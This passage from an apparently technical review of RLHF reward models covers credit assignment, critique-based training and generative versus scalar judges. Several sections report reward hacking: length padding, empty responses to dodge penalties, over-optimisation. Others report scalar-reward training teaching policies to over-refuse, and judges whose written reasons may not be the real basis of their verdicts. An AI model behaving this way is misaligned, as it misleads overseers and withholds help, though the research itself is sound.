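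New labels address the cause more directly. Developers can periodically collect preferences on the policy's current responses and retrain the reward model, which then learns about the kinds of text that the original pairs left out. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same in each round and that the distances d add up. Under these assumptions, splitting the same total distance into k rounds increases the gain by βd log k. In the numerical example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single round of training to d = 12.2 would lose its entire gain, while four rounds covering the same distance would gain about 6.8. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and they expected it to break down when the rounds become too short.

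## What a policy can and cannot learn from one number per response

Even a perfectly accurate score for a whole response doesn't show which sentences earned points and which lost them. Critics of scalar reward models therefore suspect that the policy learns blindly, like a pupil who gets a grade without comments and has little idea what to change. The technical name for this difficulty is credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a response earned its reward.

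The strong claim is that the policy can't find out which parts of its responses to change. A weaker claim is that it can, but needs many more samples than it would with an explanation. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) come close to the strong claim in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, where they write that a single reward at the end "provides no information about which tokens contributed to success". That is true of a single response, but PPO and GRPO learn from many responses at once.

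### One false sentence in 300 tokens

Suppose the policy writes eight answers, each about 300 tokens long, to the customer who wants to return a laptop. Six correctly give the return limit as 30 days, and two contain a sentence that gives it as 60. The reward model scores the correct answers 2 and the faulty ones 1. The average is 1.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.58 and each faulty one an advantage of −1.73.

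GRPO applies the same advantage, −1.73, to all 300 tokens of a faulty answer, though the false sentence may take up only 20 of them. Training therefore also lowers the probability of the other 280, including the greeting and some good advice about packaging.

Comparing the answers in the group corrects much of this, because it isolates the error even though nobody marked it. If all eight open with the same greeting, its tokens get −1.73 twice and 0.58 six times, which adds up to zero. The false sentence gets −1.73 twice with nothing to offset it, a total of −3.46, and the correct sentence totals 3.46.

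The pushes on a harmless phrase don't always cancel within a group when only some answers contain it. Suppose four of the eight answers end with "Have a great day". If exactly one of the faulty answers is among those four, the pushes on the phrase cancel. If both are, the total is −2.31, and if neither is, it is 2.31. When the phrase is unrelated to the error, the total is nonzero in 43% of such groups, but it averages out to zero. After 100 similar groups, the total push on the false sentence would be −346, while the total on the closing phrase would typically be about 15 in either direction.

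The policy can therefore learn which sentence was wrong, but it needs many samples because each incidental choice in a long answer adds noise to the update. With ten times as many independent choices, training needs roughly ten times as many samples to keep the same ratio of signal to total noise. PPO's value network can reduce the number of samples needed by concentrating the negative advantage on "60 days", but only after it has learned from the same scores that this phrase lowers them.

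More samples don't help the policy separate two features that always occur together. If every answer with the false sentence also contains an apology, the apology gets the same training signal. GRPO also can't correct an error that appears in every answer in the group. If the policy gets the limit right only 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight will contain a correct answer. A comment that the limit is 30 days could help after the first attempt.

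### How many bits a score carries

*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025), a study of fine-tuning with few trainable parameters, makes a similar argument in terms of information. In supervised learning, the model is given the right token at every position, so the number of bits it receives grows with the length of the example. In the reinforcement learning used for language models, all the information comes through the advantage, which provides a roughly constant number of bits per response. For responses thousands of tokens long, reinforcement learning therefore provides about 1,000 times less information per token than supervised learning.

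One demonstration gives a policy all 10 bits it needs to memorise a random number between 1 and 1,024. If the policy instead has to guess, and learns only whether each guess was right, it needs about 500 attempts on average. The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports 60 small training runs on a memorisation task, with results that fit the predicted gap between the two methods.

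In one of its experiments, Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 responses each. At one bit per response, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The company used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. Even the smallest version, which added 3 million parameters to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, learned as well as full fine-tuning. One would expect this if reinforcement learning gives the network little to store, though the experiment doesn't measure the number of bits directly.

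One bit per response is only a rough figure. A reward of 0 or 1 carries a full bit when the policy succeeds half the time, but only 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time. A scalar reward model's score can take many values, so it can carry more than one bit, but noise limits how much. If true quality and score errors are both normally distributed, the score carries

½ log₂(1 + SNR) bits

about quality, where SNR is the ratio of their variances. That is half a bit at a ratio of 1 and two bits at a ratio of 15. A longer response doesn't increase it.

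Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a language model on a task within a few hundred steps, even though by this count it should be hopelessly inefficient. This is probably because some bits are more relevant than others. Most of the information in a demonstration concerns its exact wording, which has little to do with whether the answer is right. A reward provides far fewer bits, but they all concern success. A pretrained model also has most of the necessary skills already, so a few relevant bits can be enough to make it use them, though they would not be enough to learn a language from scratch.

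Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this explanation in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*. Before their training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 32.0% on eight reasoning benchmarks. After GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it averaged 41.2%. When they instead fine-tuned it on high-quality written solutions, which contained far more information per problem than the reward, it averaged only 33.0%. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers raised the average from 32.0% to 34.3%.

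This defence of scalar rewards assumes that the reward measures success. The few bits from a biased reward model may instead reflect length, and the policy will learn from those just as efficiently. Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT policy, for example, gained reward almost entirely by producing longer answers.

### Reasons that never reach the policy

Standard PPO and GRPO use only a generative reward model's score, so a page of analysis identifying the false sentence about the 60 days would give the policy no information about where the error was. Writing the analysis may make the score more accurate, but the policy can learn from the analysis itself only if the training algorithm also uses its text.

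*Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared training a policy with and without showing it the reward model's critiques. The policy was Qwen3-8B, acting as an agent that could search the web, read files and run code. For each attempt at a task, the reward model wrote out its reasoning, a critique and a score between 0 and 1. One training run used GRPO with a reward equal to the correctness of the final answer plus 0.3 times the score, and discarded the critique. Another also showed the critique to the policy, let it try again, and calculated advantages over the original and revised attempts together. Neither policy received critiques at test time.

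| Benchmark | No reward model | Score only | Score and critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, tasks that need several tools | 34.0% | 36.9% | 43.7% |
| WebWalkerQA, finding facts on websites | 43.5% | 45.3% | 46.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 6.8% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| xbench, search tasks | 32.0% | 41.0% | 43.0% |

Critiques helped on every benchmark, but the gain was large only on GAIA, where it was 6.8 percentage points, or seven of the 103 questions in the text-only version. On the other three benchmarks, most of the improvement came from the score alone. The run with critiques also trained on twice as many attempts per question, which may explain part of its advantage.

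### Learning from corrected answers

An agent that practises revising its work may get better only at revising. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found this problem when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on conversations in which it answered, received a critique and answered again. On Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about who is lying, ordinary GRPO on these conversations gave 35% accuracy on first answers, compared with 37% for GRPO without critiques. The policy had learned to use critiques that it would not have at test time. But the same training raised accuracy on another puzzle from 13% to 95%.

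Their solution was to remove the critique from the context before the update. The policy writes a revised answer with the critique in view, but training then makes that revised answer more likely as a response to the original question. The advantage is

reward of the revised answer − average reward of the first answers

Comparing each revised answer with the other revised answers, as is usual, would fail when critiques work well. If every revised answer is correct, each gets a reward of 1 and the average is also 1, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. If a quarter of the first answers were correct, their average reward is 0.25, and comparing the revised answers with that average gives each an advantage of 0.75.

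This method reached 80% on Knights and Knaves. Song and colleagues also tested a second method, which trains the policy to predict the critique of its own answer alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. The prediction task is supervised learning, so the policy gets information from every token of the critique. This second method reached 88%. The gains were much smaller on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 53% with GRPO to 55% and 57% with the two methods.

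Replacing the critiques with a sentence that only stated whether the answer was correct gave worse results, so the critiques' content mattered. But the critiques came from a model with 235 billion parameters, almost 30 times as many as the policy. Some of the gain may therefore come from information about the solution that the stronger model supplied, rather than from an explanation of the score.

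Zhang and colleagues' method, Critique-GRPO, also trains the policy to produce revised answers without seeing the critique. It generates revisions only when all the policy's first answers to a question are wrong, then adds some of the revisions to the group, choosing correct ones where possible. It also gives extra weight to tokens to which the policy assigns low probability, so that the policy learns more from unfamiliar solutions. The table shows average accuracy on the same eight benchmarks. The closest baseline is Dr. GRPO, the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

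| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Critique-GRPO, message that the answer is wrong | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO, same message plus the correct final answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique | 47.1% | 68.3% |

Training with a message that contained no more information than the reward still gave more than two fifths of the improvement over Dr. GRPO. That part can't be due to an explanation, and probably comes from the extra attempts at hard questions and the extra weight on unlikely tokens. When Zhang and colleagues added the components one at a time to Qwen2.5-7B's training, using critiques raised the average score by 0.6 points, choosing better revisions added 0.7, and reweighting the tokens added 3.1. But the reweighting needs revised answers to work on, so part of that last gain is also due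 to the critiques.

Step-by-step critiques were much more useful than messages that an answer was wrong on questions that ordinary training had failed to teach. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions. When it was told that those answers were wrong and revised them, 2% of the revisions were correct. Adding the correct final answer to the message made no difference. After step-by-step critiques, 36% of the revisions were correct.

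This happened even though only 60% of those critiques were valid. A bad critique can do more harm than an unhelpful one. When Critique-GRPO uses a model as the critic, the critique's verdict also determines the reward, so one mistake can make both the revision and the reward wrong.

### Giving each token its own credit

A critique can also identify faulty tokens without a revised answer. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The policy writes an answer and receives feedback, such as an error message from running its code. The same model then processes the question again with the feedback added, and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of the original answer. The advantage of a token is

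A_t = log [p(token | question, feedback, earlier tokens) / p(token | question, earlier tokens)]

In the laptop example, the feedback might be that the limit is 30 days. If the policy gave "60" a probability of 0.3, and the feedback lowers that to 0.01, the advantage of "60" is −3.4. The greeting is about as likely as before, so its advantage is close to zero. SDPO doesn't need to sample other answers to find the error. It also calculates advantages for tokens the policy could have written instead, so "30" gets a positive one.

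SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on recent programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench from 27.9% to 48.8%, while an improved version of GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Because no larger model supplied the feedback, this result is better evidence for the value of explanations than experiments that use a powerful critic.

Hübotter and colleagues then averaged the token advantages into one number per response, which removed all information about where the errors were. This version did worse than full SDPO but better than GRPO. Part of the benefit of detailed feedback therefore remains when the feedback is reduced to one number, and the rest depends on identifying the right tokens.

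The policy must also be capable of using the feedback. SDPO helped larger models most, and with Qwen2.5-1.5B it did worse than GRPO. A weak model may read an error message and still not recognise which part of its code caused the error, which makes the token advantages wrong. The method can also become unstable because the policy acts as its own teacher. When the teacher changed with every update, training eventually diverged, and accuracy never exceeded 36%. With a teacher that stayed fixed or changed slowly, the policy reached 49% to 51%.

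When no text feedback was available, the researchers used a correct answer from the same group instead. This method averaged 70.2% accuracy across science questions and tool-use tasks, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. GRPO was still more accurate in biology for both models they trained.

Token-level advantages can also give credit to the wrong tokens. In a programming solution that Shen and colleagues examined, self-distillation gave stock phrases such as "To solve this problem efficiently" nearly as much credit as the choice of algorithm. To correct this, they pair the same answer and feedback with an unrelated question and recalculate each token's probability. Tokens that remain likely are probably generic, so the method reduces their advantage. The method had the best overall results in their comparison with GRPO and SDPO, although the improvement over SDPO was modest where SDPO already worked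 well.

### Using the location of an error to improve one number

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested a judge that can locate errors but gives the policy only a number. The judge is a language model with about 27 billion parameters. It assigns probabilities to the possible answers to multiple-choice questions about a response, without writing any text. They used it to train the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, without the division by the standard deviation.

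In the main experiment, the reward was the judge's probability that the final answer was correct. After 100 steps, accuracy on MATH500 had risen from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the answer key gave 76.9%, and training with random rewards gave 72.8%. The policy therefore improved almost as much as it did with the answer key, even though its scores came without explanations and from a judge that had no access to the correct answers. This is strong evidence that a policy can learn from a bare number, at least in mathematics.

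They then turned to 1,758 problems that the policy usually failed. When all eight answers to a problem are wrong, an answer key gives them all a reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing from them under GRPO. To distinguish between them, the judge estimates the probability that each step contains the first error, and the reward for a wrong answer is half the expected share of steps before that error. If a solution has ten steps and the judge assigns a probability of 1 to step 9, the reward is 0.5 × 8/10 = 0.4. If it assigns that probability to step 2 instead, the reward is 0.05. Correct answers still get a reward of 1.

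The judge did find real errors. When the policy restarted 800 failed solutions just before the step the judge had flagged, it reached the right answer 13.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% when it restarted just after that step. When the step was chosen at random, restarting before or after it made almost no difference.

But GRPO doesn't use the location of the error to decide which tokens to change. It gives every token in the solution the same advantage, so a solution that goes wrong at step 9 may become more likely as a whole, including the faulty step. After 50 steps of training on the hard problems, accuracy on MATH500 was 75.7% with the step credit and 75.3% with the answer key alone, a difference well within the margin of error. With the judge's own estimate of correctness in place of the answer key, it was 74.1%. The judge was overconfident on the hard problems, giving the policy's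 answers an average reward of 0.28 when only 17% were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each experiment with a single random seed, so small differences between the methods are unreliable.

### Tests with preferences instead of answer keys

Most of these experiments used mathematics, code or agent tasks with verifiable answers. A program can check whether a revised solution is correct, which limits the damage from a bad critique. RLHF usually has no such check. If a critic is biased toward padded answers, its critique may lead to more padding, and it may then give the padded revision a higher score.

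Song and colleagues' creative writing results are closer to RLHF, because a language model scored the writing. On LitBench, a story-writing benchmark, the average score out of 10 rose from 6.8 with GRPO to 8.8 when the policy learned from revised stories. On WritingBench, which also covers other kinds of writing, it rose from 5.9 to 6.7. Text feedback can evidently help where no answer key exists, but these scores are a language model's judgments and may not match what readers want.

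*Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, by Zhou, Ji and colleagues, provides the closest test because it uses PPO and ordinary preference pairs, with no extra labels. Its reward model learns to rewrite responses. Given the rejected response from a pair, it learns to output the preferred one, and given the preferred response, to reproduce it.

To score a new response, the reward model writes its own version. Each token of the policy's response scores 1 point until the two versions diverge. After that, the method feeds the policy's response to the reward model one token at a time and checks whether the model would have chosen the same next token. A match scores 0 and a mismatch scores -1. This gives the policy corrections on individual tokens, but doesn't explain them.

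Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B to answer risky questions safely, summarize dialogues and summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the results with those of PPO using a conventional scalar reward model. Averaged over the two models and three tasks, PPO with token-level rewards won 76.9% of the comparisons. When PPO received only the sum of the token rewards for each response, it still won 73.5%. Most of the advantage over the scalar model therefore came from a better overall score for each response, and only a small part from rewarding tokens separately.

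The safety task was an exception. PPO with the scalar model taught the policies to refuse too much, and their average helpfulness score from a separate reward model fell sharply. Token-level rewards prevented most of that fall, but using only their total for each response prevented less of it.

| Policy | Before training | Scalar reward model | Sum of token rewards | Token-level rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
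| Gemma-2B | −3.45 | −9.57 | −9.16 | −4.14 |
| Llama2-7B | −2.65 | −12.23 | −8.22 | −4.03 |

GPT-4 also rated both policies safer when they were trained with token-level rewards than with the scalar model. If this holds for larger models, it would be a good reason to use token-level rewards when a policy can easily score well by refusing everything.

Finer rewards can still be hacked. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the negative token scores, Gemma-2B produced empty responses 68.5% of the time and Llama2-7B 86% of the time, because an empty response can't lose points. Even with the positive scores restored, the method penalises a good answer worded differently from the reward model's version.

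## Whether reward models that write reasons do better

Standard PPO and GRPO use only the score, so a generative reward model is worth the extra compute mainly if its verdicts are better. Developers may also value being able to read its reasons when a verdict looks wrong.

### From a written critique to a number

During training, the policy writes several responses to a prompt. A program copies the prompt and one or more responses into a second prompt for the reward model, with instructions to evaluate the responses and sometimes a list of criteria. The reward model writes a critique and ends with a verdict in a fixed format, such as a rating for each response or the letter of the better one. The program extracts the verdict and converts it to a number, which PPO or GRPO uses to calculate advantages as usual.

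In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built DeepSeek-GRM from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. DeepSeek-GRM also writes its own criteria. For the customer's question about returning a laptop, it might write that the answer should state the correct time limit and be polite. It then critiques each response against these criteria and scores it from 1 to 10 in whole numbers, perhaps 8 for the answer that gives the limit as 30 days and 3 for the one that gives it as 60.

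Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on sampled judgements that agreed with the preference labels. They then trained it with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 if the labelled best response got the highest score and −1 otherwise. This reward does not depend on whether the critique is sound.

A scalar reward model always gives a response the same score, but DeepSeek-GRM can write different principles and critiques each time it runs. Liu and colleagues therefore run it up to 32 times, shuffling the responses, and add up the scores. This averages out errors that vary between runs and allows finer distinctions than a scale of ten values. They also trained a scalar reward model to predict whether each judgement is correct, and used its scores, which come without reasons, to discard the worst half of the runs.

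The table compares DeepSeek-GRM with a Bradley-Terry scalar model that Liu and colleagues trained from the same Gemma model on compatible data. PPE is a benchmark with one part based on human preferences and another on answers that a program can check. RMB is another general benchmark for reward models.

| Benchmark | Scalar model | DeepSeek-GRM, one run | DeepSeek-GRM, 32 runs, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
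| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.0 | 90.4 |
| PPE, human preferences | 68.3 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 66.7 | 59.8 | 63.2 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| Average | 68.6 | 69.9 | 72.8 |

With one run, the generative model's average is only 1.3 points higher, and it does worse on checkable answers, where one might expect written reasoning to help most. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models detect hidden features of correct solutions, while a generative model has to reason well enough to check the solution itself. Repeated runs help, but with diminishing returns. Without the filter, going from one sampled run to eight raised the average from 67.9 to 70.6, and another 24 runs added 0.4 points.

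Writing principles raised the average from 67.5 to 69.9. The content of the principles mattered too. On the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, an untrained Gemma model scored 59.1 without principles, 64.0 with its own, and 68.0 with principles that had led GPT-4o to the right verdict. The researchers used the correct labels to select that last set, which gave it an unfair advantage.

DeepSeek-GRM addresses two of the complaints about scalar models. It gives developers an explanation to read, and repeated runs can reduce random error, though not a bias that appears in every run. Whole-number scores also make ties more common, which is useful when responses are equally good, but GRPO still magnifies a one-point difference.

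Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-GRM on benchmarks but did not use it to train a policy. They write that its low efficiency compared with scalar models hinders large-scale use in reinforcement learning.

### Criteria that developers can edit

DeepSeek-GRM writes new principles for each prompt, so a developer who dislikes them has to retrain the model or change its instructions. Jia and colleagues at Alibaba developed the Open Rubric System (OpenRS), which keeps its standards in an editable document called a meta-rubric. A language model with no training as a judge follows this document to choose criteria, weight them, and identify unacceptable failures.

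To compare two responses, the judge lists their differences, writes weighted criteria based on those differences, and gives a verdict from −2 to 2 on each criterion. A separate program then calculates the weighted average:

s = Σ w_k v_k / Σ w_k

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k and v_k is the verdict on it. Suppose the polite answer with the wrong time limit is compared with the curt correct answer and gets −2 for accuracy and 2 for courtesy. If accuracy has a weight of 4 and courtesy a weight of 1, the polite answer scores −1.2. With equal weights, it would tie with the curt answer at 0. A scalar model might produce the same tie, but here the developer can see the weights and edit the meta-rubric so that factual errors count for more. During GRPO training, each response is compared with one randomly chosen response from its group, which takes far fewer comparisons than judging every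 pair. Rules that a program can check, such as a word limit, add or subtract a fixed amount.

Human preferences still shape the result, because Jia and colleagues had a language model propose changes to the general meta-rubric and kept the versions that agreed best with about 2,000 human-labelled pairs. With a 235-billion-parameter Qwen judge, this tuning raised OpenRS's score on RewardBench 2 from 85.4 to 90.7.

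Across four benchmarks, that judge averaged 89.4, compared with 84.3 for the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with eight billion parameters. The difference in size makes this a poor test of the method. In a fairer comparison, with Qwen3-8B used for both, OpenRS averaged 82.6 and the Skywork scalar model 77.6, although the scalar model was ahead on two of the four benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and the Chinese part of PPE. The Llama-based scalar model beat both on average, but training it took 26 million preference pairs, which makes OpenRS's results with an untrained judge impressive.

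Jia and colleagues also trained a large policy with each kind of reward. It averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks with OpenRS and 68.4 with a scalar reward model. Most of that gain came from JudgeMark-v2, a test of how well a model grades writing, where the policy scored 54.4 with OpenRS and 43.8 with the scalar model. The average on the other four was about one point higher with OpenRS, though the emotional intelligence score was slightly lower. When OpenRS rated responses separately instead of comparing them, the policy averaged 69.4, so comparison accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. The experiment covers only one policy, and the judge's size may explain some of the gain.

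Separate ratings are harder to use because, as *MatrixReward* (2026) points out, a rubric makes the standards explicit but doesn't create a common numerical scale. Two judgements based on the same criterion may still differ on whether a small omission deserves a 6 or a 7. Comparing the responses directly avoids some of this difficulty.

### More accurate judges that trained worse policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against written reasons. It compares generative judges that reason before choosing the better of two stories with judges that answer at once.

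They first trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on 21,000 pairs of human-written stories, treating the story with more Reddit votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its verdicts as labels to train smaller judges with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. At every size, the reasoning judges matched the reference judge's verdicts on human-written stories more often than the direct judges did.

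Each judge then trained a policy by online direct preference optimization. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the policy learned to favour the winner. Pairs with contradictory verdicts were discarded. The reference judge rated the policies throughout training on the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into ratings.

The table shows how much higher the policy's best rating was with the direct judge than with the reasoning judge.

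| Policy size | Judge size | Lead with the direct judge (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) |

The direct judge produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings. Its average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The interval excludes zero in five settings, but it covers only uncertainty in the recorded comparisons. Repeating the training could change the results by more than these intervals suggest.

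Reasoning did not prevent over-optimisation. In one run with a four-billion-parameter policy and judge, the policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. More training could also make a reasoning judge less useful. A version that matched 79.2% of the reference labels trained a better policy than a later version that matched 82.3%.

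The study does not show that reasoning caused the difference, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The direct judges were trained by supervised fine-tuning on the correct verdicts, and the reasoning judges by GRPO. The reference judge also answers directly and comes from the same Qwen3 family as the others, so it may make the same mistakes as the smaller direct judges and overrate the policies trained with them.

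A follow-up with a different judge gives some reason to worry about this. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model compared 80 pairs of stories from the best policies in two of the settings. It preferred the story from the policy trained with the direct judge in 42 pairs, or 52.5% (interval 41.7% to 63.1%), which is compatible with no difference or a modest advantage for either policy. High ratings also did not guarantee varied writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with the direct judge began with the same line.

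The experiment covers only creative writing, where readers may find it hard to say why they prefer one story. Reasoning may help more when there are facts to check. The experiment also includes no scalar reward model. Like scalar models, the direct judges give no reasons, but they read both stories at once. The study is therefore evidence that reasoning can fail to improve a reward, but it provides little evidence about whether a scalar model would have done better.

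### Good at ranking, poor at scoring

Direct preference optimization uses a judge's choice directly, but PPO and GRPO need a numerical reward. *EvoRS* (2026) observes that recent work has made rubrics more adaptive but has mostly not changed how judgments are converted into rewards. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conversion can waste much of a generative model's knowledge.

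In one comparison, scalar and generative reward models were trained on the same 40,500 preference pairs, and the generative models also learned from the annotators' written explanations. The generative models ranked responses much more accurately than the scalar models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but produced only slightly better policies when their token probabilities served as scores. With three-billion-parameter reward models, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 31.4% with the generative model and 30.5% with the scalar one.

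To get a score this way, the generative model compares the policy's response, labelled A, with a reference response, labelled B. The score is the probability it gives to the token "A" as its verdict. But the model writes its critique first, and the critique usually determines the verdict. Once the model has explained why A is better, it gives "A" a probability close to 1, whether A is slightly better or far better. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in a model that rated responses individually, where 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Responses of different quality can therefore get nearly the same score, which gives the policy little usable information about which is best.

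Ranking-based reward construction (RRC) uses only the verdicts. In one version, the generative model compares every pair of responses in the group, and each response earns 0.1 for every other response it beats. If the verdicts form a cycle, a procedure based on the Kemeny rule searches for a ranking that contradicts as few verdicts as possible. In the other version, the model compares each response with a fixed set of anchor responses, written in advance by a reference policy, and the response earns 0.1 for each anchor it beats. Either version can repeat each comparison eight times and take the majority verdict.

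The table shows results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama policy that reasons before answering, with reward models of the same size. WildBench is a benchmark of difficult requests from real users.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Scalar score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
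| Generative, token probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Generative, wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Generative, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Generative, anchors and eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

With token probabilities, the generative model led the scalar model on two benchmarks and trailed it on the other two, but with win counts it was well ahead on all four. Extra computation alone did not explain the gain. When Wang and colleagues averaged the probabilities from a matching number of runs of the smaller generative model, the win rate on AlpacaEval was 30.1%, against about 36% for either version of RRC.

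Wang and colleagues say that win counts also reflect how much better one response is than another. This is doubtful for comparisons within the group, because a consistent ranking always produces the same set of rewards, however close the responses are. Pref-GRPO's win rates have the same limitation. Anchors can reflect these differences better, because eight equally good responses may beat the same anchors and get the same reward. This might be one reason why anchors gave better results.

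The experiment also doesn't show how much the written reasons contributed. Wang and colleagues did not convert the scalar model's scores to ranks or compare them with anchors, so scalar models might gain some of the same improvement from those changes. Their scalar models also never saw the annotators' explanations. The RRC results are good evidence that developers had been using generative models badly, but weaker evidence that the critiques themselves produced the better policies.

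Raychev and colleagues trained their policies directly on the judges' choices, so poor conversion can't explain their results. They suggest that because GRPO rewarded the reasoning judges only for the final verdict, the judges may have learned arguments that fit the training pairs but failed on the policy's new stories.

### Right verdicts from poor critiques

A judge choosing between two responses will be right half the time even if its critique is worthless. If the labels favour longer responses, a judge that always finds some reason to prefer the longer one will be right more often, and training that rewards only correct verdicts will often reinforce its critiques. In a mathematics problem with thousands of possible answers, bad reasoning rarely leads to the right one, so rewarding correct answers is much safer.

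Several groups have tried to reward good critiques as well as correct verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares the main arguments in the model's critique with those in a human critique of the same pair of responses. The reward for the critique is an F1 score, which is high only if the model makes most of the human's points and adds few others. Human critiques are expensive, so another model, MetaRM, learns to estimate this reward for pairs without them.

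Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, object that a single similarity score discards most of what a human critique contains. Their method trains a helper model on 12,000 human critiques to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. A second helper marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. If m points are matched, u are missing and e are incorrect, the quality of the critique is

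q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

With three matched, one missing and one incorrect, q is 0.67. An error lowers q more than an omission does. The reward model gets 0 for a wrong verdict, however good its critique, and 1 + λq for a right one, where λ sets the weight of the critique.

If every sampled judgement of a pair is wrong, the reward model learns nothing from that pair under GRPO. EnGRICH then shows the model which points one of its critiques missed or got wrong, without revealing the correct verdict, and asks for a new judgement. If the new verdict is right, the new judgement replaces the failed one in the update. Li and colleagues trained two reward models this way, using another 48,000 pairs that had only preference labels. Both did better on seven benchmarks than when trained on verdicts alone. The helpers are needed only during training.

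*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on which differences between responses a critique relies on. Its reward model lists the differences, labels each as material or immaterial, writes criteria based on the material ones, and then judges the responses. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. A larger model wrote the criteria for the training examples without seeing the full responses, which made it harder to invent criteria to justify a preference it had already formed.

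During reinforcement learning, the reward is

R = (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) × (share of reference differences matched)

The reference differences come from the larger model's judgements, keeping only those that agree with human labels. A correct verdict supported by three of four reference differences earns 0.75. A vague claim can match only one difference, and extra claims are ignored, so the model can't gain by listing everything it notices. One weakness is that this method divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, so when all the verdicts in a group are correct, small matching errors can produce large updates. EnGRICH leaves out this division.

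The eight-billion-parameter version of RightDiff scored 86.1 on RewardBench and 76.1 on RM-Bench. Its average of 81.1 was the best in the comparison, ahead of 79.1 for ArmoRM, the scalar model built from separate criteria. But ArmoRM scored higher on RewardBench (90.4), and the comparison leaves out newer scalar models. The Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 averages 92.8 on RM-Bench, so Chen and colleagues are wrong to claim that they surpassed all open reward models.

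They also used RightDiff's verdicts to train policies with direct preference optimization, and report higher win rates on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval that don't rely on length. This supports the verdicts more than the critiques, since the policies learned only which response had won. *R-Align* offers more direct evidence that critique quality matters for training, because its two generative models had similar benchmark scores but opposite effects on the policy.

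### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

A critique can match human reasons without having caused the verdict. A reward model could learn to write the points that people usually make while still choosing based on response length. Readers would find such a model more convincing, which could make its bias harder to notice.

Some evidence suggests that a reward model can write a critique and still base its score mostly on the response itself. Liu and colleagues tested CLoud, which writes a critique and then uses a reward head to produce a scalar score. Averaging eight runs instead of using one raised its benchmark average by only 0.3 points, compared with 2.7 for DeepSeek-GRM. They attribute the small gain to CLoud's scores, which hardly varied even when its critiques changed a lot. They also found that when they told a model which response was best, it sometimes took shortcuts in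 its critique to reach that conclusion, particularly on reasoning tasks.

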